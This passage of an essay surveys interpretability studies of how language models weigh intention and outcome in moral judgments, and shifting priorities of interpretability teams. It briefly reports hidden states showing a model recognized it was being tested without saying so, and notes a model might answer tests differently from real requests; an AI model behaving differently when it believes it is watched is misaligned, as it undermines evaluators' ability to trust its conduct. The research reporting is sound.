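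None of these studies includes the test in the table. Liga and colleagues vary whole acts in their pairs, rather than varying intentions and outcomes separately. Yu and colleagues compare hidden states with people's labels for texts, not with the effects of disrupting a brain. The study of the side-effect asymmetry compares the models' ratings with people's, but its patches have no human counterpart. The studies do provide evidence about the models, some of it good, that a researcher could use to plan that test.

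### From small open models to closed frontier models

The evidence also comes from models far smaller than today's leading ones. Liga and colleagues found the same broad organization in three model families, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning, which is some reason to expect it in other models. But they measured predictions of the next word after a short phrase, and didn't use the chat format even for models fine-tuned for it. A frontier model that writes a long reasoning trace spreads its computation over thousands of tokens, and the heads that matter at the last token may only retrieve a conclusion already in the text.

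Only developers can examine the hidden states of the leading closed models, because they don't give outside researchers access. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's hidden states represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. A model that recognizes a vignette as a test might answer it differently from a real request for advice, so this kind of access could matter for moral experiments too. But a description of a hidden state, like a probe result, doesn't by itself show that the information affected the answer.

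Even developers with full access to their models now emphasize complete accounts of them less. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking as they become more capable. Another is a growing need to investigate why models misbehave. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

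In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the research company Goodfire, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that researchers misread the early evidence of hopelessly tangled neurons. If he is right, tracing how a model weighs intention may be easier than that evidence suggested. Researchers would still have to compare the result with a human mechanism that they know mainly from brain scans and a few stimulation experiments.
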